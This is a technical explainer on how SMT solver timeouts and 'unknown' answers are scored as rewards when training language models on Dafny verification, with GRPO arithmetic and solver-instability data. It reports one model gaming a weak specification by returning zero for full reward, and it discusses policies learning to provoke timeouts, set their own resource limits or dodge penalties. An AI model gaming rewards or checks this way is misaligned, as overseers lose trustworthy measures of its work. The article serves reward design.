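# How SMT solver timeouts and "unknown" answers are scored as reward in reinforcement learning

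## From solver answers to a training reward

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, is a program that takes a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Software engineers use SMT solvers to check that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to try. More recently, researchers have used the same checks to train language models. The model writes a program, the solver checks it, and the result becomes the reward the model learns from.

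Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each answer the model produces. A proof that the program is correct earns full reward, and a demonstrated violation earns none. But a solver can also run out of time or return "unknown", in which case the check hasn't established whether the program is correct. The training code must still assign the model's answer a reward or leave it out, and the model adapts to whichever the designers choose.

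### How a program becomes a question for the solver

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its users write, next to the code, what must hold before a piece of code runs (a precondition, marked `requires`) and what must hold afterwards (a postcondition, marked `ensures`). Here is a variant of an early example from Dafny's *Getting Started* guide, a method that computes an absolute value:

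```
method Abs(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if n >= 0 { r := n; } else { r := -n; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the whole specification: whatever integer `n` the caller passes in, the result `r` is not negative. Running the method cannot establish this, since there are infinitely many integers to try. The verifier instead reduces the program and its specification to proof obligations, logical statements that must all hold if the program is to meet the specification. The `if` splits this method into two paths, and each path yields one obligation:

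- if n ≥ 0 and r = n, then r ≥ 0;
- if n < 0 and r = −n, then r ≥ 0.

Longer programs yield many more obligations. According to Dafny's documentation on verification performance, an obligation arises for every postcondition just before a method returns and for every precondition wherever one method calls another. A loop adds its invariants, statements that must hold before the loop starts and after each pass. Dafny also checks conditions that the programmer doesn't write down, such as an array index staying within bounds or a divisor not being zero. While it works on one obligation, Dafny may assume certain others, namely the precondition of the current method and, after a call, the postcondition of the called method. By default, Dafny combines all the obligations of one method into a single query.

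According to *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language named Boogie, and the Boogie tool then proves each assertion with Z3.

There is a mismatch to get over here. An obligation is a claim about all values, while a solver searches for one set of values. Negation connects the two: a statement is valid, meaning true under every choice of values, exactly when no choice makes its negation true. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics proves this for propositional logic in its lecture notes and draws the practical conclusion, that anyone who wants a theorem prover need only build a checker for unsatisfiability. So the verifier asks the solver for a violation. For the second path of `Abs`, without the bookkeeping that Boogie adds, the query looks like this in the language of SMT-LIB (2026), a common standard for SMT solvers:

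```
(declare-const n Int)
(declare-const r Int)
(assert (< n 0))
(assert (= r (- n)))
(assert (not (>= r 0)))
(check-sat)
```

The first two `assert` lines describe the path, where n is negative and r equals −n. The third adds the violation, that r is not at least zero. No pair of integers satisfies all three, so the solver answers "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which proves the obligation. If the programmer had forgotten the minus sign, the second assertion would equate r with n, and n = −1, r = −1 would satisfy all three. The solver would answer "sat" and could print those values as a counterexample, showing that `Abs(-1)` returns −1.

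### The three outcomes of a check

`Abs` is so simple that a solver will always settle it. For harder formulas, SMT-LIB provides a third reply, "unknown", meaning that the search was inconclusive, although the formula itself either has a satisfying choice of values or has none. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* explains that after "sat" the user can request the values the solver found. After "unsat", some solvers can produce a proof that other software can check independently. After "unknown", the user can request a reason, such as the solver running out of memory or its procedure being incomplete for this class of formula. SMT-LIB also allows the user to request values after "unknown", but because the search was inconclusive, those values are not by themselves a counterexample. If the surrounding program enforces a time limit by stopping the solver, it may receive no reply at all.

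A model's answer usually produces several proof obligations. The answer is *proved* if the solver proves all of them and *rejected* if the solver finds a counterexample to at least one. Any other outcome is *no verdict*, including timeouts, "unknown" replies and solver crashes. Common causes are hard arithmetic, heavy use of "for all" statements and tight limits. A program that does not compile never reaches the solver, and the reward code can turn it down directly.

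For scoring, an answer is *correct* when all its proof obligations are true, whether or not the solver proves them. The answer includes everything the model submits, including loop invariants and other hints to the verifier, so a sound algorithm with an inadequate invariant is not correct. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models against Dafny and Z3, and they note that the prover sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. Leaving aside solver bugs, a proved answer is therefore correct and a rejected answer is incorrect, while an answer with no verdict may be either. A correct answer that the verifier does not accept is a false negative.

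Correct also means correct relative to the specification. The method above would still verify if its body were `r := 0`, because the postcondition requires only a nonnegative result. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, saw a model learn this trick in training. One task about packing cowbells required only a nonnegative result, and the model returned zero and received the full reward. Weak specifications are a serious problem for this kind of training, but they are a separate problem from timeouts and "unknown" answers, because the solver does reach a verdict and is right that the program meets its specification.

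Dafny's messages do not clearly separate the three outcomes. According to its beginner's guide, a verification error has two main causes, which can be hard to tell apart: the code and the specification disagree, or Dafny was not "clever" enough to find the proof. Tan lists five outcomes of a Dafny run: parse error, compile error, verification error, timeout and verified. An "unknown" returned before the time limit has no label of its own in that list and is most likely counted as a verification error. Reward code that reads only these labels will therefore treat some cases where the solver reached no verdict as rejections, before anyone has decided how to score them.

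### Policy, reward and advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over outputs, and it answers a task by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward function assigns the finished answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward need not indicate how to repair a failed proof, because the policy finds better answers by sampling and the algorithm reinforces them.

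A reward of 1 means little by itself. On a task the model always solves it is no achievement, and on a task the model has never solved before it is exactly what training should reinforce. Some algorithms deal with this by training a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Tan, Yan and colleagues and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, all use in some form, does without one. It samples a group of G answers to the same task, scores each, and compares every answer with its own group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

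$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and population standard deviation of the group's rewards. The population form of σ divides by G. Some software divides by G − 1 instead, which shrinks every advantage in a group of eight by about 6% but doesn't change its sign. Tan adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from being zero. Tan used groups of eight answers per task, Yan and colleagues used groups of four, and Ma and colleagues used eight for their largest model and four for the others.

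A proved answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are proved. If the solver proves four answers in a group of eight and rejects the other four, with rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each proved answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer −1. If the solver proves only one of the eight, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33, so the proved answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven rejected answers about −0.38 each. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Tan describes, discards such groups for this reason.

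A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's tokens and a negative one lowers it. The training objective also limits how much a single update can gain by changing any one token's probability. In Tan's first run, this gain stopped once a token in a good answer had become 28% more probable than when the policy sampled it, or a token in a bad answer 20% less probable. Ma and colleagues give every token that the policy generated in an attempt the same advantage, even if a single loop invariant caused a timeout.

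Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, because the mean shifts by that amount too. Multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change them either, as long as the constant in the denominator is negligible, because the differences from the mean and σ both scale by that factor. Rewards of 1 for proved and 0 for rejected are therefore only a convention. For example, a scheme that gives +1 for a proof, −1 for a rejection and 0 for a timeout produces the same advantages as one that gives 1, 0 and 0.5. With three outcomes, only the position of the no-verdict score relative to the other two matters.

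### The missing number

The reward code has to apply some rule automatically, because training produces too many verifier calls for anyone to look into each timeout by hand. Tan's first training run, on 618 programming tasks, made an estimated 200,000 calls to the Dafny verifier.

Tan's simplest reward is 1 if Dafny reports the program as verified and 0 otherwise. The run used a staged version that gave 1.0 to a program that verifies, 0.1 to one that builds but does not verify, and 0.0 to the rest, with checks against cheating throughout. A program that builds and then times out therefore gets 0.1, the same as one that builds and fails verification. Ma and colleagues' environment sets a time limit on each call to the verifier and explicitly reports a timeout as a failure to verify rather than as an error of the environment itself.

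Other rules are possible. Write *u* for the no-verdict score, the reward given to an answer on which the solver reached no verdict, and keep 1 for proved and 0 for rejected. The designer can then treat a missing verdict as

- a pass, with u = 1 (a task whose correct answer is itself "Unknown" is a special case);
- a failure, with u = 0;
- something to penalize, with u below 0, so that it costs more than a rejection;
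- neutral, with u somewhere between 0 and 1, either a fixed value or one computed from the group;
- a reason for omission, in which case there is no u and the answer contributes nothing to the update.

To compare these rules on one group, suppose the policy writes eight answers to one task. The solver proves two, rejects three, and reaches no verdict on the other three, one of which is correct.

| Answers | Outcome of the check | Correct? | Reward |
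|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | proved | yes | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | rejected | no | 0 |
| 6 | no verdict | yes | u |
| 7 and 8 | no verdict | no | u |

The solver reached a verdict on five of the eight answers, a decided rate of 62.5%. It confirmed two of the three correct answers. The third column is for the reader only. The reward code receives only the outcome of the check, so any rule it applies must treat answers 6, 7 and 8 alike.

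Unless the rule omits the undecided answers, the mean and the standard deviation of the group are

$$\mu = \frac{2 + 3u}{8}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{12 - 12u + 15u^2}}{8}$$

Both depend on u, so the number chosen for the three undecided answers also changes the advantages of the five decided ones, although their rewards stay at 1 and 0.

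## Why a solver gives no verdict, and how far the policy controls it

The table does not show why answers 6, 7 and 8 in the example group ended without a verdict. The text of an answer shapes the query that the solver receives, so the choice of u can influence how the policy learns to write. If timeouts were random, the choice of u would do little more than add noise to training.

### Arithmetic that no procedure can settle

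Solvers cannot settle some queries because there are limits on what any algorithm can decide. Integer formulas that use only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers are decidable, meaning that some procedure can settle every one of them in finite time, though possibly a very long time. No such procedure exists once formulas may multiply variables by each other. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich built on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson to complete the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in the integers.

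This limit affects queries that have no solution, which in program verification come from correct programs. If a query without "for all" statements does have a solution (a counterexample), a solver could in principle find it by trying all integers in turn. Practical solvers combine several incomplete methods. When these fail, the solver returns "unknown" or keeps searching until it hits a limit.

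Products of variables occur in ordinary code. A program that stores a grid of width w in a flat array keeps row i, column j at position i·w + j, so a proof that this position is within bounds involves the product i·w. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) traces the first report of unstable proofs to the developers of Ironclad Apps, a verified-software project, who noticed them in nonlinear integer queries. The team behind vWasm, a verified compiler, switched off Z3's nonlinear arithmetic solver.

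### Quantifiers, and one fact stated in two ways

A solver handles a "for all x" statement (a quantifier) by picking particular values of x and working with the resulting instances, because it cannot go through every x. Program verifiers usually configure the solver to use E-matching, in which each quantifier carries a pattern and the solver creates an instance whenever a term in the query matches that pattern.

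*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a query that asserts f(0) > 0, f(3) < 0, and f(x + 1) > f(x) for all x. The pattern is f(x). The term f(0) matches it and gives the instance f(1) > f(0). This instance contains a new term, f(1), which also matches. After the instances for x = 0, 1 and 2, the solver has f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0. This contradicts f(3) < 0, so the solver answers "unsat".

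Without the third assertion there is no contradiction, and the chain f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on never ends. Solvers therefore cap the depth of such chains and return "unknown" if they find no contradiction within the cap. The cap is hard to set because, as Cebeci and colleagues put it, too few instances lead to "unknown" and too many to a timeout. Some quantifiers create two new matching terms with every instance, so the number of instances roughly doubles with each extra level of depth.

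How deep the solver has to go depends on how the author of the program states a fact. Over the integers, these two statements are equivalent:

- f(x) < f(x + 1) for all x;
- f(x) < f(y) for all x and y with x < y.

The neighbour form is the special case y = x + 1 of the pairwise form, and the pairwise form follows from the neighbour form by induction. If the query also asserts f(0) > 0 and f(1000) < 0, the solver needs a chain of 1,000 instances of the neighbour form to reach the contradiction, and a depth cap of 100 stops it well before then. With the pairwise form, and f(x) and f(y) together as the pattern, the solver needs only one instance (x = 0, y = 1000), which creates no new terms.

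The gap widens if the query mentions f(n) for an unspecified positive n instead of f(1000). No cap is then high enough for the neighbour form, because n may lie beyond the last instance and E-matching does not perform induction. The pairwise form still needs only one instance.

A loop invariant for a sorted array can compare each element with its neighbour or with every later element. The two forms are equivalent, but a solver may prove an answer that uses one and reach no verdict on an answer that uses the other, even if both answers use the same algorithm and meet the same specification.

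Quantifiers also affect the results for incorrect programs. A solver restricted to E-matching can derive a contradiction but cannot establish that none exists, so on a query with quantifiers it returns "unsat" or "unknown" or times out, and hardly ever returns "sat". Because Dafny's queries rely heavily on quantifiers, many incorrect programs end in "unknown" without a confirmed counterexample and so, strictly speaking, get no verdict either.

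The order of the search can also decide the outcome. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues examined a Dafny lemma that states seven powers of two, from 2⁸ to 2⁶⁴. Dafny defines the power function by a recursive quantifier, and a depth cap of 100 allowed at most 32 unfoldings, too few to reach 2⁶⁴ from scratch. Depending only on the random seed, Z3 either reused the unfoldings from the smaller powers and proved the lemma, or quickly returned "unknown". Doubling the cap to 200 made the proof reliable.

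### Searches that are finite but too large

Queries over bit-vectors, the fixed-width integers of real hardware, are decidable because there are only finitely many values to try. But two 32-bit variables have 2⁶⁴ combinations. Z3 often translates such a query into one true-or-false variable per bit and passes it to a solver for propositional logic. The encoding of an addition grows in proportion to the width, whereas multiplying two 32-bit variables starts from 1,024 one-bit products.

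Z3 can be slow even on a query with only four 32-bit variables, as in one case that Cebeci and colleagues reduced to 14 lines. The query contains the equation b = arr + c·i, where c is a constant. This equation is redundant because arr can take whatever value makes it true, yet Z3's running time depended heavily on c. Z3 finished instantly for every c when one setting was changed so that it no longer translated the query into bits.

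The search space also grows with the number of either-or conditions, because k independent ones allow 2^k combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without visiting them, but it is hard to predict when they will succeed. The Clang static analyzer looks for bugs in C and C++ code and uses Z3 to weed out false alarms. In *[analyzer][RFC] Taming Z3 query times*, one of its developers describes a query of about 120 lines that ran in a few milliseconds. With about ten lines added, the same query ran for more than an hour before he killed Z3.

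A solver can run out of memory before it runs out of time, and whether it does depends partly on what else is running on the machine. In their 2026 evaluation, Cebeci and colleagues had to drop two queries because running 100 variants of either one in parallel exhausted a machine with 503 GiB of memory. A training run that checks a whole batch of answers at once can cause the same kind of failure, which depends as much on the batch as on the answer being checked.

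### Time limits and resource limits

A time limit caps elapsed seconds, so the same program, checked with the same query and solver, can earn different rewards depending on how busy the machine is. Suppose a check needs 12 seconds of processor time on one core and the limit is 20 seconds. On an idle machine the solver finishes and the answer earns 1. If the solver shares the core equally with another process, the check would need 24 seconds, so it times out and the answer earns u.

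The error also affects the other answers in the group. In the earlier example of eight answers, with u = 0, the two proved answers each have an advantage of about +1.73. If answer 2 times out because the machine is busy, its advantage drops to about −0.38, and training makes a correct program less probable. Answer 1's advantage rises to about +2.65, although the answer itself is unchanged. Machine load can also change during a run. As the policy learns to write programs that compile, more of them reach the solver, and more time out unless the operator adds machines.

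A resource limit caps the solver's count of its internal steps. According to cvc5's *Resource limits*, this count is meant to be deterministic and to grow with running time, linearly if possible. It rises when the solver generates a lemma, makes a decision, restarts its search or performs certain other steps. With the same binary, settings and query, the check should stop at the same point on a busy machine as on an idle one. The equivalent option in Z3 is `rlimit`. Benics (2020), in *[analyzer][z3] Limit Z3 without timeouts*, recommended it for the Clang analyzer because timeouts are not deterministic.

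However, the count is a poor measure of time. Lopes (2020), in a reply of the same title, pointed out that `rlimit` adds up operations from very different algorithms, so one query may exhaust it during preprocessing and another deep in the search. Across more than 200 C and C++ projects, *[analyzer][RFC] Taming Z3 query times* found no useful correlation between Z3's count and its running time. Some queries ran for over an hour while barely adding to the count, so training code that sets only a resource limit can hang.

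The usual remedy is to set both a step limit and a time limit. The Clang developers chose 400,000 steps and 300 milliseconds per query, but with such a short time limit, users found that identical runs on the same code gave different bug reports. Differences remained with only the time limits switched off, and disappeared only when all the new limits were off. The largest difference was six reports, and the analyzer has other sources of randomness, such as an ordering that depends on memory addresses, so this doesn't prove that Z3's step count is unreliable. For training, it makes sense to let the step limit stop most hard queries and to set the time limit high enough that it stops only the exceptions. The harness (the program that runs the checks and computes the rewards) should also record which limit ended each check.

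cvc5 can overrun its per-query time limit if a subroutine works for a long time without reporting any steps. Zhou and colleagues warn that step counts are not comparable between solvers or even between versions of one solver, and they chose elapsed time for their own experiments. The unit of a limit can also change between versions. According to Softpedia's *Dafny Changelog*, Dafny used to multiply the value of its resource-limit flags by 1,000 before passing it to Z3 and then stopped, so a training setup that kept its old value through that upgrade would have cut its limit to a thousandth.

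### How often harmless rewriting changes the outcome

A solver is unstable when changing a query without affecting its meaning changes the result or greatly changes the solving time. Zhou and colleagues measured this instability on 17,043 queries from six verification projects written with Dafny and two other tools. All the queries came from finished proofs, so the expected answer was always "unsat". They shuffled the order of assertions, renamed symbols and changed the solver's random seed, running 60 variants of each query for each kind of change with a limit of 60 seconds. Roughly, they counted a query as unstable if the solver proved between 5% and 95% of its variants.

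With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and 5.0% in the worst project. These figures probably understate the problem for a model in training. The projects were final versions whose developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs, while a policy submits first drafts. The study also did not count a query as unstable if its successful variants took, on average, at least 80% of the time limit, although these cases also degrade the reward.

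Zhou and colleagues extended the time limit to 150 seconds for two projects. This reduced the number of queries that the solver failed on in every variant, but barely changed the share that were unstable.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, studied other kinds of query and included cvc5. They ran 60,000 shuffled variants with a 20-minute limit. They chose some of the original queries at random. The other, "hard" queries had timed out on Z3, cvc5 or both. The table gives the share of unstable queries.

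| Source of queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Solver competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

(Bounded model checking and symbolic execution both search a program for errors automatically.) The figures for cvc5 on hard queries are low because it finished only about one in ten of those variants, so most of the queries counted as unsolvable; they don't show that cvc5 is steady. Among queries that the solver finished in every variant, the harder ones also varied more in running time, relative to their average. Timeouts fall on hard queries by definition, so the outcome is least repeatable on the queries where u applies.

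The solver's version also affects whether it reaches a verdict. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable under Z3 4.8.5 but unstable under 4.8.8, released eleven months later. Two small code changes to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement accounted for 192 of them. A newer version can also give more verdicts. Z3 5.0 has a new way of counting instantiation depth that no longer depends on the order of the search. When Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 5,500 variants of 55 mostly unstable queries, "unknown" replies fell from 489 to 29, while timeouts barely changed, from 1,813 to 1,779.

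Researchers disagree about whether instability is inherent in SMT solving. Cebeci and colleagues studied 11 unstable queries and traced each to a fixable cause: six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to a mismatch between what verifier developers expected and how Z3 treats patterns. They conjecture that most instability in practice also has fixable causes. Eleven queries that were not selected systematically are too few to settle the question, and each took several days of expert work. Even if the conjecture is right, a training run is still subject to any instability in the solver it starts with.

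### Where "unknown" disappears in the toolchain

Distinctions among the causes of a missing verdict get lost on the way from the solver to the reward code. In SMT-LIB, a caller can request the reason for an "unknown" answer with `:reason-unknown`, and cvc5 supplies an explanation if a query reaches its resource limit or its per-query time limit. If the overall time limit runs out, however, cvc5 prints a message and ends the whole process, and the caller must work out the outcome from the output. The verification company Certora separates such cases in its reports. It lists a job that hits the two-hour limit as a global problem and a timeout of a single solver run under the rule in question.

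Dafny reports less. It points to the location of an assertion it fails to prove, but for a timeout it names by default only the definition that timed out. A user can have Dafny split the work into batches, each of which can succeed, fail or time out. A run that exceeds its resource limit gets the label "out of resources", according to the documentation of Darum, a tool that measures the resources Dafny proofs use.

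An "unknown" that arrives early, because the solver ran out of instances to try, most likely counts as a verification error, as Tan's list of outcomes suggested. E-matching rarely allows the answer "sat", so a verifier that reported only confirmed counterexamples would report no error for most wrong programs. A bug report that Rustan Leino, the creator of Dafny, filed with Z3's developers fits this reading. Its title was "Unexpected proof failure due to minor input tweak", and when Cebeci and colleagues tested the query, every variant quickly returned "unknown". This is still an inference about Dafny and Boogie, and their behaviour may differ between versions. Anyone building a reward can check it by saving the query, running Z3 on it alone and comparing the result with Dafny's message.

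If the inference holds, u applies only to timeouts and exhausted resources, so changing u cannot raise the reward for a correct program whose awkward invariant makes the solver return "unknown" early.

A missing verdict can also be treated as a positive one. The Clang analyzer used to drop a bug report when Z3 ruled it out and keep it when Z3 confirmed it or timed out, so the user saw the same warning in both of the latter cases. According to *[analyzer][RFC] Taming Z3 query times*, treating timeouts as rejections would have changed the outcome for only 161 of 471,489 groups of reports. But the programmers who wrote the analyzed code had nothing to gain from a timeout, so this figure doesn't predict how often timeouts would affect the outcome for a policy that does.

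### What the policy can and cannot influence

In the usual setup, the task fixes the specification and the policy writes everything else that goes into the query: the code, loop invariants, intermediate assertions and any helper lemmas. The policy can state a fact about all pairs of elements or only about neighbouring ones, multiply two variables or keep a running sum, and choose between unbounded integers and bit-vectors if the task leaves the data types open. It also determines how much other context the query contains. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to context that the proof does not need.

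Experience with human authors suggests that this influence is large. Zhou and colleagues found that almost none of vWasm's queries were unstable under any version of Z3 they tried. vWasm's developers credited their use of few quantifiers, hand-picked patterns, little background material and no nonlinear solver. Part of the Komodo security monitor existed both in Dafny and in a framework that restricts developers to decidable logic. On comparable features, 4.27% of queries were unstable in the Dafny version and 0.52% in the restricted version, though other differences between the two may explain part of the gap. The verifier also matters. For Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found no unstable queries among 363 from one project and 5 among 1,472 from another.

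A policy can make missing verdicts more or less frequent, and making them more frequent takes less skill. The vWasm team did a great deal of manual work to keep its proofs stable, while ten extra lines in the Clang example increased solving time from milliseconds to more than an hour. If a writing habit makes missing verdicts more frequent and u rewards them, the update reinforces that habit along with everything else in the answer, whether or not the policy understands the solver.

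The policy can influence the verdict through names and order, which is hard to notice. For one Dafny query that Cebeci and colleagues studied, Z3 succeeded with every random seed under the original names, but its search grew unmanageably large with every seed after Dafny normalized them. Such an effect is repeatable if the solver doesn't change, so a policy could learn to favour names or an order of lemmas that happen to suit one version of Z3.

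The policy should not be able to change the limits, the solver version or the seed. Dafny accepts a resource limit as an attribute in the program text, `{:resource_limit N}`, so a policy that may write arbitrary Dafny can set its own limit unless the harness removes or rejects the attribute. The policy also has some control over machine load, because its answers that are slow to verify compete with its other answers for the same processors.

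Freezing the solver keeps the reward consistent during a run, but it ties what the policy learns to that solver. Human developers have run into the same dependence. Three of the six projects in the *Mariposa* study were notably less stable under newer versions of Z3 than under the version their developers had used. When Zhou and colleagues converted the queries of Komodo's Dafny version into a format that cvc5 accepts, cvc5 solved only about 14% of them.

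## No verdict scored as failure or penalized

Most reward code treats a missing verdict as a failure and sets u = 0. This takes no extra programming, since code that only checks whether the verifier accepted an answer already behaves this way. It also keeps wrong programs from earning the full reward, barring solver bugs. However, correct answers that the solver fails to prove are scored as failures too. The policy influences which answers the solver fails to prove, so the rule also changes how the policy writes.

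### Correct and decided together

With u = 0, an answer earns 1 if the solver proves it and 0 in every other case. Its expected reward is the probability of a proof, which requires that the answer be correct and that the solver reach a verdict on it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(\text{correct and decided}) = P(\text{correct}) \cdot P(\text{decided} \mid \text{correct})$$

Suppose a policy can answer a task in a plain style or an elaborate one. Plain answers are correct 50% of the time, and the solver decides 95% of them. Elaborate answers are correct 70% of the time, but the solver decides only 60% of them. If correctness and decidability are independent, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for plain answers and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for elaborate ones. Training therefore moves the policy toward the plain style, although plain answers are wrong more often. The elaborate style would earn the same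 reward if the solver decided about 68% of its answers, so a faster machine or a longer time limit could make training favor it instead.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the reward depends on the decided rate among correct answers, which can differ greatly from the overall decided rate. Of the elaborate answers, 30% are wrong and 40% end without a verdict. If the undecided answers include all the wrong ones, the solver proves 60% of the total, and the elaborate style easily earns the higher reward. If the undecided answers are all correct, the solver proves only 30%. The first case is plausible for Dafny, where the solver rarely confirms a counterexample, so wrong programs may make up much of the undecided share.

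The same formula applies to unstable proofs. An answer that the solver proves with half of all random seeds earns 0.5 on average, so training also favors proofs that succeed reliably.

GRPO does not maximize this expected reward exactly, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a large group, this standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a proof on that task, so the division gives more weight to tasks with p near 0 or 1. Within any one task, the update still raises the probability of a proof.

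Scoring timeouts and "unknown" answers as 0 gives the policy no reason to learn to favor outputs that leave the solver without a verdict. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the solver rejects it or times out, and a correct answer earns more when the solver proves it than when the solver times out.

How much harm the rule does depends on how people use the programs later. If they run the same solver with the same limit and discard whatever it doesn't prove, a correct program without a verdict is useless to them, and the reward measures what they need. If they allow the solver an hour per program, or have an engineer repair awkward proofs, training will have steered the policy away from programs they would have accepted.

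In the example group of eight answers, u = 0 gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two proved answers each have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six have −0.58. Answer 6, which is correct but undecided, is among those six, so the update makes it less probable, as it does the five wrong answers. If the solver had proved it, its advantage would have been +1.29.

### Groups without a single proof

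GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability of such a uniform group when rewards are 0 or 1:

$$P(\text{uniform group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The term $p^G$ is the chance that all G answers succeed, and $(1-p)^G$ is the chance that they all fail. Uniform success is mostly harmless because the policy has already learned the task, but uniform failure occurs on the hard tasks, where the policy has the most to learn.

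With u = 0, p is the probability of a proof, so missing verdicts make it more common for every answer in a group to be scored as a failure. Suppose the policy answers a hard task correctly 10% of the time. If the solver proves every correct answer, a group of eight contains no proof 43% of the time. If the solver proves only half of the correct answers, p falls to 0.05 and the share rises to 66%. In the additional 23% of groups, the policy solved a task it nearly always fails, but the update does not reinforce the correct answer because the solver did not prove it. With groups of four, as Yan and colleagues used, the shares are 66% and 81%.

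Agrawal and colleagues measured how common uniform failure is on mathematics problems whose answers are checked automatically, without an SMT solver. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of MATH problems with no successful attempt fell from 45.6% before training to 39.9% after one pass through the data. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder DAPO-MATH problems, the share fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%. They also note that a uniform group may still change the model, because many GRPO setups add a KL term that pulls the policy back toward a reference model. When the advantages are all zero, only this term affects the update, and it can undo earlier progress on hard problems.

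To fix this, they use a trained model to score the individual reasoning steps in groups that fail completely, while groups with mixed results rely on the verifier alone. They report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. For program verification, such a fallback would have to distinguish promising undecided proofs from hopeless ones, which their experiments do not test.

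### When a timeout costs more than a wrong answer

A designer may want missing verdicts to cost more than rejections. Timeouts are expensive, because each one occupies a processor for the full limit and can hold up the whole batch. A penalty of c for a missing verdict (u = −c) changes the expected reward to

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(\text{proved}) - c \cdot P(\text{no verdict})$$

With c = 1, the plain style from the earlier example earns 0.475 − 0.05 = 0.425, and the elaborate style earns 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02. The gap between them grows from 0.055 to 0.405. An elaborate answer now earns barely more than one the solver is certain to reject, which earns 0. On a harder task, a style that is correct 30% of the time and that the solver can decide 40% of the time would earn 0.12 − 0.60 = −0.48, so the policy would do better by submitting an obviously wrong program.

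The same thing happens in the example group. With u = −1, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.78, which gives these advantages:

| Answers | Outcome | Correct? | Advantage, u = 0 | Advantage, u = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | proved | yes | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | rejected | no | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| 6 | no verdict | yes | −0.58 | −1.12 |
| 7 and 8 | no verdict | no | −0.58 | −1.12 |

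The three rejected answers now have a positive advantage, so training reinforces programs that the solver has shown to be wrong. It also pushes down answer 6, which is correct, about twice as hard as before. A rejected answer gets a positive advantage when the penalties in its group add up to more than the rewards for proofs. With two proofs and three missing verdicts, that happens when c exceeds 2/3.

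A smaller penalty avoids this in groups that contain a proof. With c = 0.02, the rejected answers in the example have an advantage of −0.55 and the undecided ones −0.60, so the penalty hardly matters. But in a group without a proof, the size of the penalty makes no difference. If the solver rejects six of eight answers and reaches no verdict on the other two, the mean is −c/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43c. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels c, so each rejected answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each undecided one −1.73, whether c is 1 or 0.02. Only the small constant that some implementations add to the standard deviation before dividing can reduce this effect.

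If u = 0, every attempt in a group with no proof gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. With a penalty, rewards differ between attempts that fail quickly and attempts that time out, and dividing by σ turns this difference into a full-strength signal to fail quickly. Most groups on hard tasks contain no proof, so the policy may learn mostly from the penalty there. A designer can avoid this by applying the penalty only in groups with at least one proof, or by not dividing by σ.

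Dafny probably reports an "unknown" returned before the time limit as a verification error. If so, a penalty for results labeled as timeouts would not apply to it. The policy could then avoid the penalty by writing quantifiers that give the solver too little information, without increasing the number of programs proved.

### Penalties in published rewards

The harshest published rule among these examples comes from a system without a solver. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a "judge", a model that decides whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can answer success, failure or uncertain. If it is uncertain, it can have a separate model inspect the computer for further evidence, in at most two rounds. Its reward depends on the verdict and on whether it asked for an inspection:

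| Final verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

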